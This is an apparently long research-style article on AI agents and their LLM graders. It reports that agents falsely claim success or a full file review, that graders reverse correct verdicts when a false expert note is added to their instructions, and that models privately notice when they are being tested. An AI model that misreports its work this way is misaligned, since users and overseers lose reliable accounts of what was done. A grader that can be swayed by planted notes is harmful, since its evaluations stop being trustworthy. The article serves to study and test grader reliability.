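Agents also claim success when they have failed. In a shop task described in *GAUGE* (2026), a customer played by a language model asked an agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to a purple V-neck in size S. The agent said it had changed both orders, but one was never changed. The customer was satisfied and ended the conversation, and human raters gave the run 5.5 out of 7. A grader with access to the database could have checked the orders directly.

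These runs are the reverse of those Cao and colleagues studied, where the database was right and the procedure wrong. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted them among 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent's last message falsely claimed success in 45% of airline failures and almost half of shop failures, but only 3% of telecoms failures. Customers in the telecoms tasks can check the agent's work themselves, which may discourage false claims, but Advani cautions that the tasks differ in other ways too. On AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, the share was 75.8%, excluding agents that never admit failure and runs that ended without any claim.

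Advani then asked five language models to tell false successes from real ones and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a grader rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.58 when it read the whole run and 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's last message. The agent's confident closing words seem to have made false successes harder to detect. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) also found that graders can give more weight to an agent's account of its work than to the recorded evidence.

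Advani tested a simple program that looks only at words and phrases. It scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on tasks it had not seen. The program had learned the typical wording of false successes and did not check whether anything in the database had changed, so it is another reviewer that is often right without examining the evidence. Its score fell to 0.70 or below when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse.

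Advani's comparison doesn't match each failed run with a correct version of the same run, because real failures don't come with one. The false and real successes may therefore differ in difficulty or length, which could have raised or lowered the graders' scores. The graders, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, are also old by now.

Newer agents still misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, to review sets of files. They then checked the agents' tool calls to see which files had been opened. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line counted as reading the file. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the final report claimed a full review or didn't disclose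 the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on controlling robots, Claude Code claimed to have completed the task in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%.

Newer graders, however, seem much better at catching false claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written for real users and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that picks out each claim in a report and compares it with the record of the agent's work. Its macro-F1, which averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93%. A detector that flagged every report would not score well on this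 measure.

The same model scored about 80% when Yang and colleagues gave it the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. As in the refund desk case, a grader with all the evidence did better when its instructions specified what to check. The detector's checklist came from other conversations in the same collection, so the detector may do worse on agents that make different mistakes.

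## Tool-using graders told the verdict in advance

Mahoney had to guess what his reviewers expected to find. With a language model, an experimenter can create the expectation by adding a sentence to its instructions. In November 2026, Brown and colleagues did this to graders that could use tools to check the agent's work. They added a false claim that an expert had already passed or failed the run.

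Real graders often receive such notes, which may be a comment from a human reviewer or a label from a cheaper model that screened the run first. Tools make graders more accurate. In *AJ-Bench*, they raised the average F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, by 0.13, to 0.72. One might also expect tools to protect a grader from a mistaken note.

### One false sentence

Brown and colleagues tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two models with freely downloadable weights, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The graders judged about 980 agent runs from five datasets:

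- SWE-Bench-Verified (500 runs), where agents fix reported bugs in software
- AJ-Bench Deep Search (156), where they answer questions by searching the web
- AJ-Bench Filesystem (129), where they organise files
- Terminal-Bench-2.0 (112), where they work on a command line
- AJ-Bench Postgres (83), where they query or change a database.

Each dataset has its own way of establishing which runs succeeded, so the experimenters knew the right verdicts.

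Each grader judged every run three times without a note, and the majority judgment counted as its verdict. It then judged the run three more times with a note that contradicted this verdict. If the grader had passed the run, then according to the note a domain expert had "determined with confidence" that some requirements were unmet. If it had failed the run, the expert had supposedly found that the agent met all of them. The majority of these three judgments was the new verdict.

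A harmful flip is a change from a correct verdict to a wrong one, and a helpful flip is the reverse. The rates are

- harmful flip rate = harmful flips / verdicts that were correct without the note
- helpful flip rate = helpful flips / verdicts that were wrong without the note.

In one run, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without a note, the grader counted 200 new rows, checked their ID numbers and the fields that had to be empty, and compared several records with the task. It passed the run with a confidence of 0.99.

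The grader told of the expert's failing verdict ran much the same checks and found the same 200 rows. It then recounted the rows to try to reconcile them with the expert's claim. It concluded that the database strongly indicated success, but wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment" and failed the run with a confidence of 0.7. It listed the expert's verdict as evidence alongside the results of its own queries.

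### How often the graders gave way

These are the totals over all five datasets.

| Grader | Accuracy without the note | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 63% |

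Brown and colleagues put the harm at up to 40% of correct verdicts overturned, which matches the average of Opus's rates on the five datasets. Rates on single datasets range from 3% for Sonnet on the software bugs to 77% for Qwen on the databases, where it gave up 36 of 47 correct verdicts.

Opus was the most accurate grader without the notes and the least accurate with them. Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed, because the notes corrected about as many of its verdicts as they spoiled. Sonnet may have had an advantage, since the agent in the software and command-line runs was also Sonnet 4.6, and a grader that favours its own work would be harder to persuade to fail it. But even excluding the software bugs, which make up half the runs, Sonnet abandoned 20% of its correct verdicts and Opus abandoned 40%.

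Some of these flips would have happened without any note. If a grader judges a particular run correctly 80% of the time, the majority of three attempts will be wrong about 10% of the time. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the three attempts without the note, so they can't subtract these chance flips. This matters most for a weaker note, in which someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" thought the agent might have failed. Averaged over graders and datasets, the weaker note overturned 11% of correct verdicts and the expert's note overturned 31%. Chance could explain much of the 11%, but it can't explain the 20-point difference because it affects both figures about equally.

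The Claude graders made harmful flips more often in runs where they took more turns, while the two open-weight graders made them less often in longer runs. All four correlations were weak, between −0.27 and 0.23. They also don't show that extra checking causes flips, because the graders decided how long to investigate, and a run that is hard to judge may both take more turns and leave more room for doubt.

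False claims of failure were more effective than false claims of success on four of the five datasets.

| Dataset | Correct passes turned into fails | Correct fails turned into passes |
|---|---|---|
| Postgres | 61% | 34% |
| Filesystem | 50% | 18% |
| Deep Search | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-Bench-Verified | 21% | 36% |

One possible reason is that a run passes only if the agent meets every requirement, so a grader told to expect failure can keep looking until it finds something to object to. Brown and colleagues suggest that the exception arises because agents fixing software usually leave passing tests behind, which makes it harder to persuade a grader that the agents failed.

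### What makes a note persuasive

Brown and colleagues also varied the wording of the note, using only Sonnet 4.6. For this they needed a finer measure than pass or fail. The grader received a failed run and a list of seven or nine types of error, and marked which of them the run contained. The note named every type on the list. The effect of the note is

(types marked with the note − types marked without it) / (types on the list − types marked without it).

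If the grader marks two of seven types without the note and four with it, the effect is 2/5, or 40%.

| What varied | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | States that the errors are present | 65% |
| | Flags the errors and asks the grader to check for them | 22% |
| Confidence | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Appearing to" | 35% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |
| Claimed source | Domain expert | 80% |
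| | No source | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier language-model grader | 38% |

A note's effect depended heavily on whether it made a claim and how confidently it did so. A note that named a source without claiming anything had about the same effect as filler text of the same length. Attributing a claim to an expert added 18 points to its effect compared with giving no source, but attributing it to a machine reduced the effect. The strongest note had an effect of 77% when placed in the grader's general instructions and 43% as a message at the end of the agent's record.

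All the runs had failed, so some of the errors on the list were really there, and the note may have helped the grader find them. These percentages therefore don't measure the grader's mistakes.

### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips by how the grader arrived at them.

- **Over-trust.** The grader investigates properly and finds evidence for the right verdict, then changes its verdict to match the note. The 200 rows are an example.
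- **Invented evidence.** The grader makes up a fact or a requirement. After confirming that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, one grader decided that the agent must have been working in the wrong copy of the folder, although it was the copy the grader had been asked to judge.
- **Stopping early.** The grader skips a decisive check. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up its own table of 12. Without a note, the grader made 30 tool calls, discovered this and rated the work 25% complete. When told that an expert had found the work complete, it stopped after 11 calls and gave it 95%.

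Three language models assigned each flip to one of these categories by majority vote, with Opus 4.7 breaking ties. They compared the grader's records for the same run with and without a note, and were also given the right verdict. By this count, over-trust made up 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's, while the two open-weight graders' flips were spread more evenly across the categories. The analysis also covered ratings such as overall quality, which have no independent right answer.

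To check the models' labels, three people independently sorted 97 harmful flips in pass-or-fail verdicts. All three agreed on 76% of them. By majority vote, 73% were over-trust, 18% were stopping early and 9% were invented evidence. The models chose the same category as the human majority for 74% of the flips, but they probably overcounted invented evidence, which they found 26 times and the human majority found nine times. Over-trust was the most common category in both sets of labels.

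Some cases of over-trust are less clear-cut. One agent had to identify five instruments in a museum and called one of them a huqin. The museum calls it an erhu, which is a Chinese fiddle in the huqin family. Without a note, the grader treated this as a minor inaccuracy and passed the run. With a note that the work was incomplete, it treated the same fact as an error and failed the run. But the grader had also failed the run in one of its three attempts without a note, so the note changed the verdict in a close case, which is easier to defend than overruling a count of 200 rows.

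### Helpful flips and the cost of remedies

A note can also help a grader catch an error. One agent wrongly claimed that a film appeared on a director's published list of favourites. The page with the list was blocked, and without a note, the grader assumed the claim was right. When a note told it that the work was incomplete, the grader found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film wasn't listed.

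In 33% of helpful flips, the grader investigated better, as it did here. In another 38%, it reinterpreted evidence it already had, and in the remaining 29% it adopted the note's verdict, which happened to be right. *BASIL* (2025) describes a similar accident. If a model revises its beliefs too little, deferring to a user can move it closer to the answer Bayes' rule gives without improving its reasoning.

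Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidelines distilled from the grader's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist that requires evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that overturns a fail if it cites no specific failure | 16% | 29% |

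The rates without a remedy differ from the 11% and 33% in Sonnet's totals, so they are best compared only with the other rows. The checklist did little to reduce harmful flips, perhaps because an over-trusting grader has usually collected the evidence already. The one-line instruction worked best, but Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of note the grader would see, so it may do worse against other kinds of note.

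The paper stresses that the instruction removed more percentage points of helpful flips than of harmful ones. But Sonnet had far more correct verdicts to lose than wrong ones to fix. If a grader is right 75% of the time and receives a contradicting note on each of 1,000 runs, it makes about 135 harmful and 75 helpful flips without the instruction, and about 38 and 30 with it. The net loss falls from 60 verdicts to about 8, so the instruction was clearly worth having in this experiment.

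It might not be worth having elsewhere, because the experiment used unusually bad notes. Each note contradicted a grader that was right about three-quarters of the time, so about three-quarters of the notes were false. Suppose instead that a share *a* of the notes is correct, whether or not the grader is, and that notes which agree with the grader change nothing. With harmful flip rate *h* and helpful flip rate *k*, the notes change the grader's accuracy by

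0.25 × *a* × *k* − 0.75 × (1 − *a*) × *h*.

| Share of notes that are correct | Change without the instruction | Change with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 points | −0.4 points |
| 68% | +0.8 points | +0.8 points |
| 90% | +5.4 points | +2.3 points |

On these assumptions, the instruction improves accuracy only if fewer than about 68% of the notes are correct. A developer therefore needs to know how reliable the notes are before telling a grader to ignore them.

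### Whether deferring is a bias at all

The graders had no way of knowing that the expert didn't exist. As with the Bayesian defence of prior beliefs, it can be reasonable to give weight to a source that is usually right. Suppose that a grader is right 76% of the time, as Opus was, that experts are right 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the chance that the expert is right is

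(0.9 × 0.24) / (0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.76) = 74%.

A grader with only these figures should defer, but it also has its own findings from the run. If it is 99% sure after counting the 200 rows, the same calculation gives the expert only an 8% chance of being right, and the grader should still pass the run. The expert also didn't name any unmet requirement in the note, which is suspicious when the grader has checked them all.

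The graders seem to have weighed the evidence to some extent. Every grader changed its verdict more often when its first one was wrong than when it was right, by between 13 and 26 percentage points. If the graders had deferred blindly, they would have abandoned right and wrong verdicts at the same rate.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much of what looks like flattery in language models is a tendency to revise answers in light of new information. They gave four models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that a wrong answer was correct. The models followed the claim more often when it came from a source described as more accurate. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. Whether the user would see the reply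 made little difference, which is hard to explain if the models were only trying to please the user.

Shapira and colleagues also found that models that resist bad advice tend to resist good advice. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. To reduce deference to the user in two smaller models, the researchers disabled 1,000 of their billions of weights. The models then also became less willing to accept correct information from credible sources. This may be why the one-line instruction removed so many helpful flips.

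Brown and colleagues accept that a grader shouldn't ignore every earlier verdict. They recommend "calibration, not censorship", meaning that a grader should credit a note only when its own investigation confirms the note's claim. This is stricter than Bayes' rule, which would give a reliable expert's claim some weight even when the grader can't confirm it.

A practical reason to be stricter is that a developer who pays for a second verdict usually wants an independent one, which they can combine with the expert's verdict without counting the expert's opinion twice.

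### Earlier scores and source labels without tools

Other experiments have given similar notes to graders that can't use tools. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number seen beforehand. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they were also told that the text was a revision and that an earlier version had received a particular score, which was really a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. The largest drop was 0.71 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose share of texts scoring 4 or more fell by 22 percentage points.

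In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one text, an earlier score of 3.9 lowered the new score about as much as a 1.0 did. The model seems to have reacted to being told that the text had fallen short before, more than to the size of the earlier score, which isn't quite anchoring in the usual sense. The extra information about revisions could also explain part of the drop.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort real business messages into three categories, with a wrong label shown as the earlier verdict. Of the 167 messages it had sorted correctly without the label, it moved 17 (10%) into the wrong category shown. Of the messages an older model had got wrong, it corrected 22% without seeing the old label and 11% with it. A warning to disregard earlier verdicts prevented the loss of accuracy on the 167 messages. In a separate test of numerical scores, the warning didn't reduce the drop,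 and asking the model to reason step by step made it larger.

Brown and colleagues' experiment shows that tools don't prevent deference, but not whether tools reduce it, because they didn't run their own graders without tools. The difference between this 10% and the 38% for Opus 4.7 doesn't show that tools make deference worse either, because the tasks, models and notes were all different.

The ranking of sources is more consistent across studies. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o to choose the better of two answers to a question and changed only the author labels. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labelled as an expert's and the other as an unknown author's, and 44% when they swapped the labels. Experts ranked above other people, who ranked above language models. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*,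 found something similar in models that answer questions rather than grade. On one set of reading questions, the models followed a wrong answer 37% of the time when nine experts had supposedly given it, and 16% when nine language models had.

Labels saying whether the grader produced the work can also bias its scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that the most common pattern was for graders to raise their scores for work labelled as their own and lower them for work labelled as another's, regardless of who had produced it.

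In the experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues, the graders never mentioned the labels in their explanations and instead cited qualities such as clarity. The grader in the database example wrote that it was deferring, which a person reading the record could catch. But the grader that invented a problem with the folder made no such admission, so searching for admissions of deference would miss some cases.

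Newer models may be harder to sway. When Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence claiming that up to 90% of people preferred the worse of two answers, none of the five language models from 2026 that they tested showed a clear bias towards that answer. But an anonymous majority may influence a model less than a confident expert does, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment by Brown and colleagues with the latest models.

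Not all graders move towards the opinions they see. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six models rate the same answers with and without the views of six other people. When everyone else was right, seeing their views made one model more generous and four models harsher. Such opposite effects can cancel out when several graders' ratings are averaged. They suggest that a grader could rate the work before seeing anyone else's opinion, then read the opinions and report whether its rating has changed. The developer would then have an independent verdict as well as any correction the opinions prompt.

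## How to build such a test for graders of AI agents

Mohammadi changed the evidence in agents' records, and Brown and colleagues changed what the grader expected. Neither experiment changed both, so neither shows whether a grader checks welcome conclusions less carefully than unwelcome ones. A test for this can take most of its parts from the experiments on human reviewers.

| Experiments on human reviewers | Test of a grader |
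|---|---|
| Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves | The data and the final reply change, so that the same steps lead to the opposite answer |
| Leopold's team planted errors in the manuscript | One step of the trajectory goes wrong and the final reply stays the same |
| One of Mahoney's groups saw no results | The grader first sees the trajectory without the decisive result and the final reply |
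| Mahoney inferred reviewers' beliefs from their journal | The experimenter measures what the grader expects, or tells it what to expect |
| Each reviewer read one version | The grader judges every version, each in a new session |

Since a model can start each session afresh, the experimenter can compare one grader's verdicts on the same task instead of comparing different reviewers.

### Four versions of one record

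Combining intact or falsified evidence with an expected or unexpected conclusion gives four versions. These would be the four for the shop's agent and a grader that expects a redesigned page to raise sales.

| | Expected conclusion: the page raised sales | Unexpected conclusion: no clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Intact evidence | The agent opens this year's marketing calendar, leaves out the discount days and finds 288 purchases in 6,000 visits | The agent takes the same steps and finds 243 purchases |
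| Falsified evidence | The agent opens last year's calendar by mistake, leaves out the days of last year's discount and finds 288 purchases | The agent makes the same mistake and finds 243 purchases |

The fault has to damage both conclusions equally. Opening the wrong calendar meets this requirement, because either reply then depends on excluding days for no good reason. Counting some of the new page's purchases twice would undermine a reported rise much more than a report of no rise. Experts who don't know the purpose of the test can rate how serious each fault is under each conclusion, and the experimenter can drop the faults with unequal ratings.

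Psychologists have long used the same design to study belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* gives this example: no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The argument is invalid, but people often accept it. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" doesn't change the logic, but people usually reject the new argument because the conclusion is now that some cigarettes are not addictive. In an experiment described in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

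Short arguments like these are too easy for strong models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models and compared their accuracy when logic and belief agreed with their accuracy when the two conflicted. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points. It reached 46.9 points for a small Llama model but was only 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A test for current graders therefore needs long records that take some effort to check.

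### Three ways to set the expectation

The simplest method is Mahoney's, which reverses the result. It assumes that the grader expects one answer more than the other. The experimenter should choose tasks where the expected answer is "yes" about half the time and "no" otherwise. Without this balance, a grader that favours positive results would appear to favour whatever it expects.

Both replies should also be worded with equal confidence, because an agent that finds no clear difference tends to write more cautiously than one that finds a rise. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), an AI referee gave a manuscript lower scores when it was phrased cautiously, while neutral and bold versions scored about the same as the original. If the replies differ in confidence, part of the apparent effect of the conclusion will be a penalty for caution.

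The experimenter can also measure the grader's own prior. In a separate session, the grader sees only the request and estimates how likely each answer is, as the models did in the biological benchmark by Igoe and colleagues. If it gives an 80% chance that the new page raised sales, a rise is the expected conclusion for that grader. If another grader expects the opposite, the experimenter can check whether the two favour opposite versions of the same record, a comparison missing from Mahoney's experiment. Tasks on which the grader has no strong expectation are also useful, because the conclusion effect should nearly vanish there. However, the probability a model states when asked may not be what influences its grading.

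The third method is to add a note to the grader's instructions that states a prior. The same record can then appear under both expectations with its data and reply unchanged. Brown and colleagues always contradicted the grader's first verdict, but a four-version test should randomize the direction of the note. Some sessions should have no note, and others a neutral note of the same length.

A note that creates an expectation about the conclusion would describe the world, with a statement such as "redesigned pages have usually raised this shop's sales." That is relevant to whether sales rose, but not to whether the agent opened the right calendar. Brown and colleagues instead told the grader what verdict an expert had reached, so their experiment measured how much the grader deferred to that verdict.

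Measuring the grader's prior is probably the best main test, because it uses expectations the grader already has. A stated prior is a good check on that test, because the experimenter assigns it at random.

### Keeping truth separate from expectation

Expected conclusions are usually true. If the unexpected versions in a test are false, a grader may mark them down because they are false rather than because they are unexpected. A simulated environment avoids this problem because the experimenter can fill one copy of the shop's database with sales that rose and another with sales that did not. The expected and unexpected replies are then each true in their own copy.

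The falsified versions need a similar decision, because a conclusion can lose its support and still be true. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced errors in the reasoning of language models and found that 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, and that another 6.0% fed into an answer that was correct anyway. An error planted at random may therefore do no harm, and a grader that ignores it may be right. The planted error has to break a step that the reply depends on.

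If this year's discount ran on the same days as last year's, the agent that opened the wrong calendar got the right answer by luck. A tool-using grader told to check only whether the answer is right could open the correct calendar, confirm the answer and reasonably pass the run. The grader's task should instead be to check whether the agent's work supports its answer.

The simplest design keeps the reply true in all four versions, so its truth can't explain any difference between the verdicts. A second set of records, in which the falsified versions also end in a false reply, would show whether the grader catches false replies more often than replies that are true only by luck.

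### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A grader judges 200 tasks, each in all four versions, and passes these shares of them.

| | Expected conclusion | Unexpected conclusion | Conclusion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact evidence | 92% | 70% | 22 points |
| Falsified evidence | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| Evidence effect | 12 points | 35 points | |

Falsifying the evidence lowers the pass rate by 12 points when the conclusion is expected and by 35 points when it is not. This 23-point difference suggests that the grader checks expected conclusions less. A reasonable prior might justify some of the 22-point gap between sound records with expected and unexpected conclusions, but it could hardly justify passing 80% of the records that have an expected conclusion and a visible, decisive fault.

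*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes the same explanation for people, called "selective scrutiny", in which they accept believable conclusions uncritically and reason more thoroughly about unbelievable ones. On a rival account, "misinterpreted necessity", belief matters only after people have worked out that the premises allow the conclusion without proving it. A grader could likewise check both conclusions equally well, notice that the wrong calendar leaves the question open, and then choose the answer it expected. Tool calls can help distinguish the two explanations. If the grader opens the marketing calendar less often when the agent reports a rise, it is checking less.

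A lower bar for welcome conclusions could also produce part of the 23 points. Suppose that the grader forms an impression of how sound each record is, that these impressions follow a bell curve, and that it passes every record above some bar. A table of the normal distribution converts each pass rate into a distance from the bar, measured in standard deviations:

- 92% becomes 1.41 and 80% becomes 0.84, so the fault lowers the impression by 0.56 when the conclusion is expected (after rounding).
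- 70% becomes 0.52 and 35% becomes −0.39, so the fault lowers it by 0.91 when the conclusion is unexpected.

If the grader had noticed the fault equally well in both cases, the expected version would have fallen from 1.41 to 0.50, a pass rate of 69%. That would be a drop of 23 points instead of 35, even though the grader checked just as carefully. So a lower bar could explain 12 points of the 23-point gap between the versions, and weaker checking would explain the other 11. The experimenter should ask for a score from 0 to 100 as well as a verdict, because the scores show how well the grader separates sound from faulty records wherever it sets the bar.

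### Paired statistics and sample size

For each task, count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and calculate

*D* = (*IU* − *FU*) − (*IE* − *FE*),

where *I* and *F* stand for intact and falsified evidence, and *E* and *U* for an expected and an unexpected conclusion. If the grader passes every version except the falsified one with the unexpected conclusion, then *D* = (1 − 0) − (1 − 1) = 1. The average of *D* over all tasks is 0.23 in the example. Its standard error is the standard deviation of *D* divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If the four verdicts on a task vary independently, the standard deviation is 0.82. With 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 23-point difference then runs from about 12 to 34 points.

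McNemar's test, which Mohammadi used for single types of fault, can test each evidence effect separately. It counts only the pairs in which the verdict changes. Suppose that, among the expected conclusions, the grader passes only the intact version in 30 tasks and only the falsified version in 6, which gives the drop of 24 in 200, or 12 percentage points. If the falsification made no difference, each of these 36 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.00007.

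A rough guide to the number of tasks needed is

*n* = 7.84 × *v* / *d*²,

where *d* is the difference to detect and *v* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the pass rates *p* of the versions involved. The constant gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the 5% significance level.

| What the test should detect | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Evidence effect of 35 points, unexpected conclusion | about 30 |
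| Evidence effect of 12 points, expected conclusion | about 130 |
| Difference of 23 points between the two | about 100 |
| A difference half as large | about 400 |
| Weaker checking, after allowing for a lower bar | about 570 |

The last figure comes from the same calculation on the bell-curve scale. All the figures assume that the four verdicts on a task are unrelated, but they usually will be related because some tasks are easier to pass in every version. With a correlation of 0.3 between the verdicts, the 23-point difference would require 70 tasks instead of 100. Experiments of this size are practical with models. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* used 150 papers in up to nine versions each and collected 23,652 reviews.

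Running each version three times still gives a sample of 200 tasks, not 600, because repeated verdicts on the same task are not independent. Mohammadi therefore calculated confidence intervals for the pooled results by resampling whole tasks. The 50 invented promises at the refund desk used only four different sentences, so Mohammadi warns that the intervals understate the uncertainty about other wordings. Planting many different faults is better than repeating a few.

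The experimenter should also publish the plan before the first run, including the prompts, the number of tasks and the main comparison. Rerunning a test on a model with a new prompt takes little time, so an experimenter can easily continue until something interesting turns up. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) compares this with habits that produced false findings in research on people, such as stopping when the results look good or switching to another outcome.

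### Controls

| Control | What the experimenter does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean parents | Includes a sound version for each of the two conclusions | A grader that objects to every record of a certain kind |
| Neutral edits | Rewords or reformats sound records with the same software that plants the faults | A reaction to edited text in general |
| Positive control | Adds some glaring faults, such as a reply that cites a query the agent never ran | A test too weak to register any fault |
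| Repeated runs | Has the grader judge every version several times | Changes of verdict that happen by chance |
| Delivery check | Confirms that the falsified step was in the text or files that the grader opened | Blaming the grader for a fault it never received |

Neutral edits are especially important when a language model rewrites the records, because the model may change their style as it plants the fault. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that a paper's linguistic features can change an AI reviewer's verdict even when the research content stays the same.

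Repeated runs matter for any reviewer. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 45 studies in which two human reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript correlated at only 0.34 on average. A model's verdicts can also change for technical reasons. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only grader after an update to the software that runs the model, only 289 of its 400 verdicts stayed the same. All four versions should therefore go through the same model and software in the same period, in random order.

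Experimenters can check delivery by saving the exact text sent to the model and searching it for the falsified step. Asking the grader what it saw is unreliable, since the AI reviewers that Alharbi tested described figures they had never received. For a tool-using grader, the log of tool calls shows which files it opened. The environment must also match the trajectory. If the experimenter changes a number in the trajectory but not in the database, a grader that reruns the query will find a mismatch that an honest mistake by the agent would not have produced. Rerunning the simulation after each change, as Mohammadi did, avoids this mismatch.

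A further safeguard is to include a grader that can't see the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares "blind" judges, which receive an output and a list of possible defects, with "informed" judges, which also receive the facts the output should respect. In the four-version test, a blind grader would see only the request and the reply, so its evidence effect should be zero apart from chance, as it was at the refund desk. If it isn't, the versions differ in something besides the evidence.

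The grader's written explanations can show whether it overlooked a fault or excused it. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) counts an explanation only if it names the planted error, not if it makes a general complaint or objects to something else. Verdicts still need to be counted separately, because in two of the cases described in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the grader named a student's key error and then gave the solution too high a score.

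However, a model's explanations are a poor guide to how expectations affect its verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, labels giving the age of an answer changed the verdicts of several models. On one dataset, Gemma 3 never acknowledged the labels in its explanations, and Qwen3-235B did so in only 5% of cases.

### Whether planted faults can stand for real ones

Software engineers have faced this question since the 1970s. In mutation testing, they make small deliberate changes to a program and count how many of the faulty copies, called mutants, its tests detect. The method assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so real faults are small, and that tests which catch simple faults will also catch complicated ones. Mohammadi points to a 2014 study by René Just and colleagues, which found that sets of tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults,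 but that some real faults had no counterpart among the mutants.

Both assumptions look weaker for agents, which can misunderstand a task from the start and base every later step on that mistake. At the refund desk, the step-checking grader flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops but only 6 of the 13 that a real agent produced. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance (exact test, *p* = 0.003).

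Experimenters can make planted faults more realistic by copying them from runs that failed in actual use. They can also let the agent continue after the fault, so that its later steps build on the mistake, and keep only the runs that end with the required reply. This takes more work than editing one step, and the runs will differ from the originals in more than one detail. Using both tightly controlled faults and more natural ones would show whether the result depends on the method.

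The same graders should also review a sample of real failures. If the graders that catch the most planted faults also catch the most real ones, the planted faults are useful for choosing between graders, even if detection rates differ between planted and real faults. But the rates for planted faults shouldn't be used to predict how many faults a grader will miss in practice. The 23-point difference in the example is less sensitive to how planted faults differ from real ones, because the same faults appear under both conclusions. It could still be larger or smaller for real faults, which may be harder to notice.

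### Whether the grader knows it is in a test

Only four of the people who answered Mahoney's questionnaire had been somewhat suspicious. Language models may suspect a test more often. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 talked about being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic took this as an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

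A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a search for such suspicions in the model's internal activity. The web page *Evaluation Awareness* summarises the findings. The model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts. The page also gives a breakdown by turn, meaning each of the model's contributions to a conversation:

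- 83.0% of turns showed no awareness of a test
- 9.4% were unclear
- 6.5% showed awareness only in the internal activity
- 0.8% showed it only in the text
- 0.3% showed it in both.

Of the 6.8% of turns with clear internal signs, only about one in 20 also mentioned a test in words. An experimenter who searches only what a grader writes could miss most of these signs.

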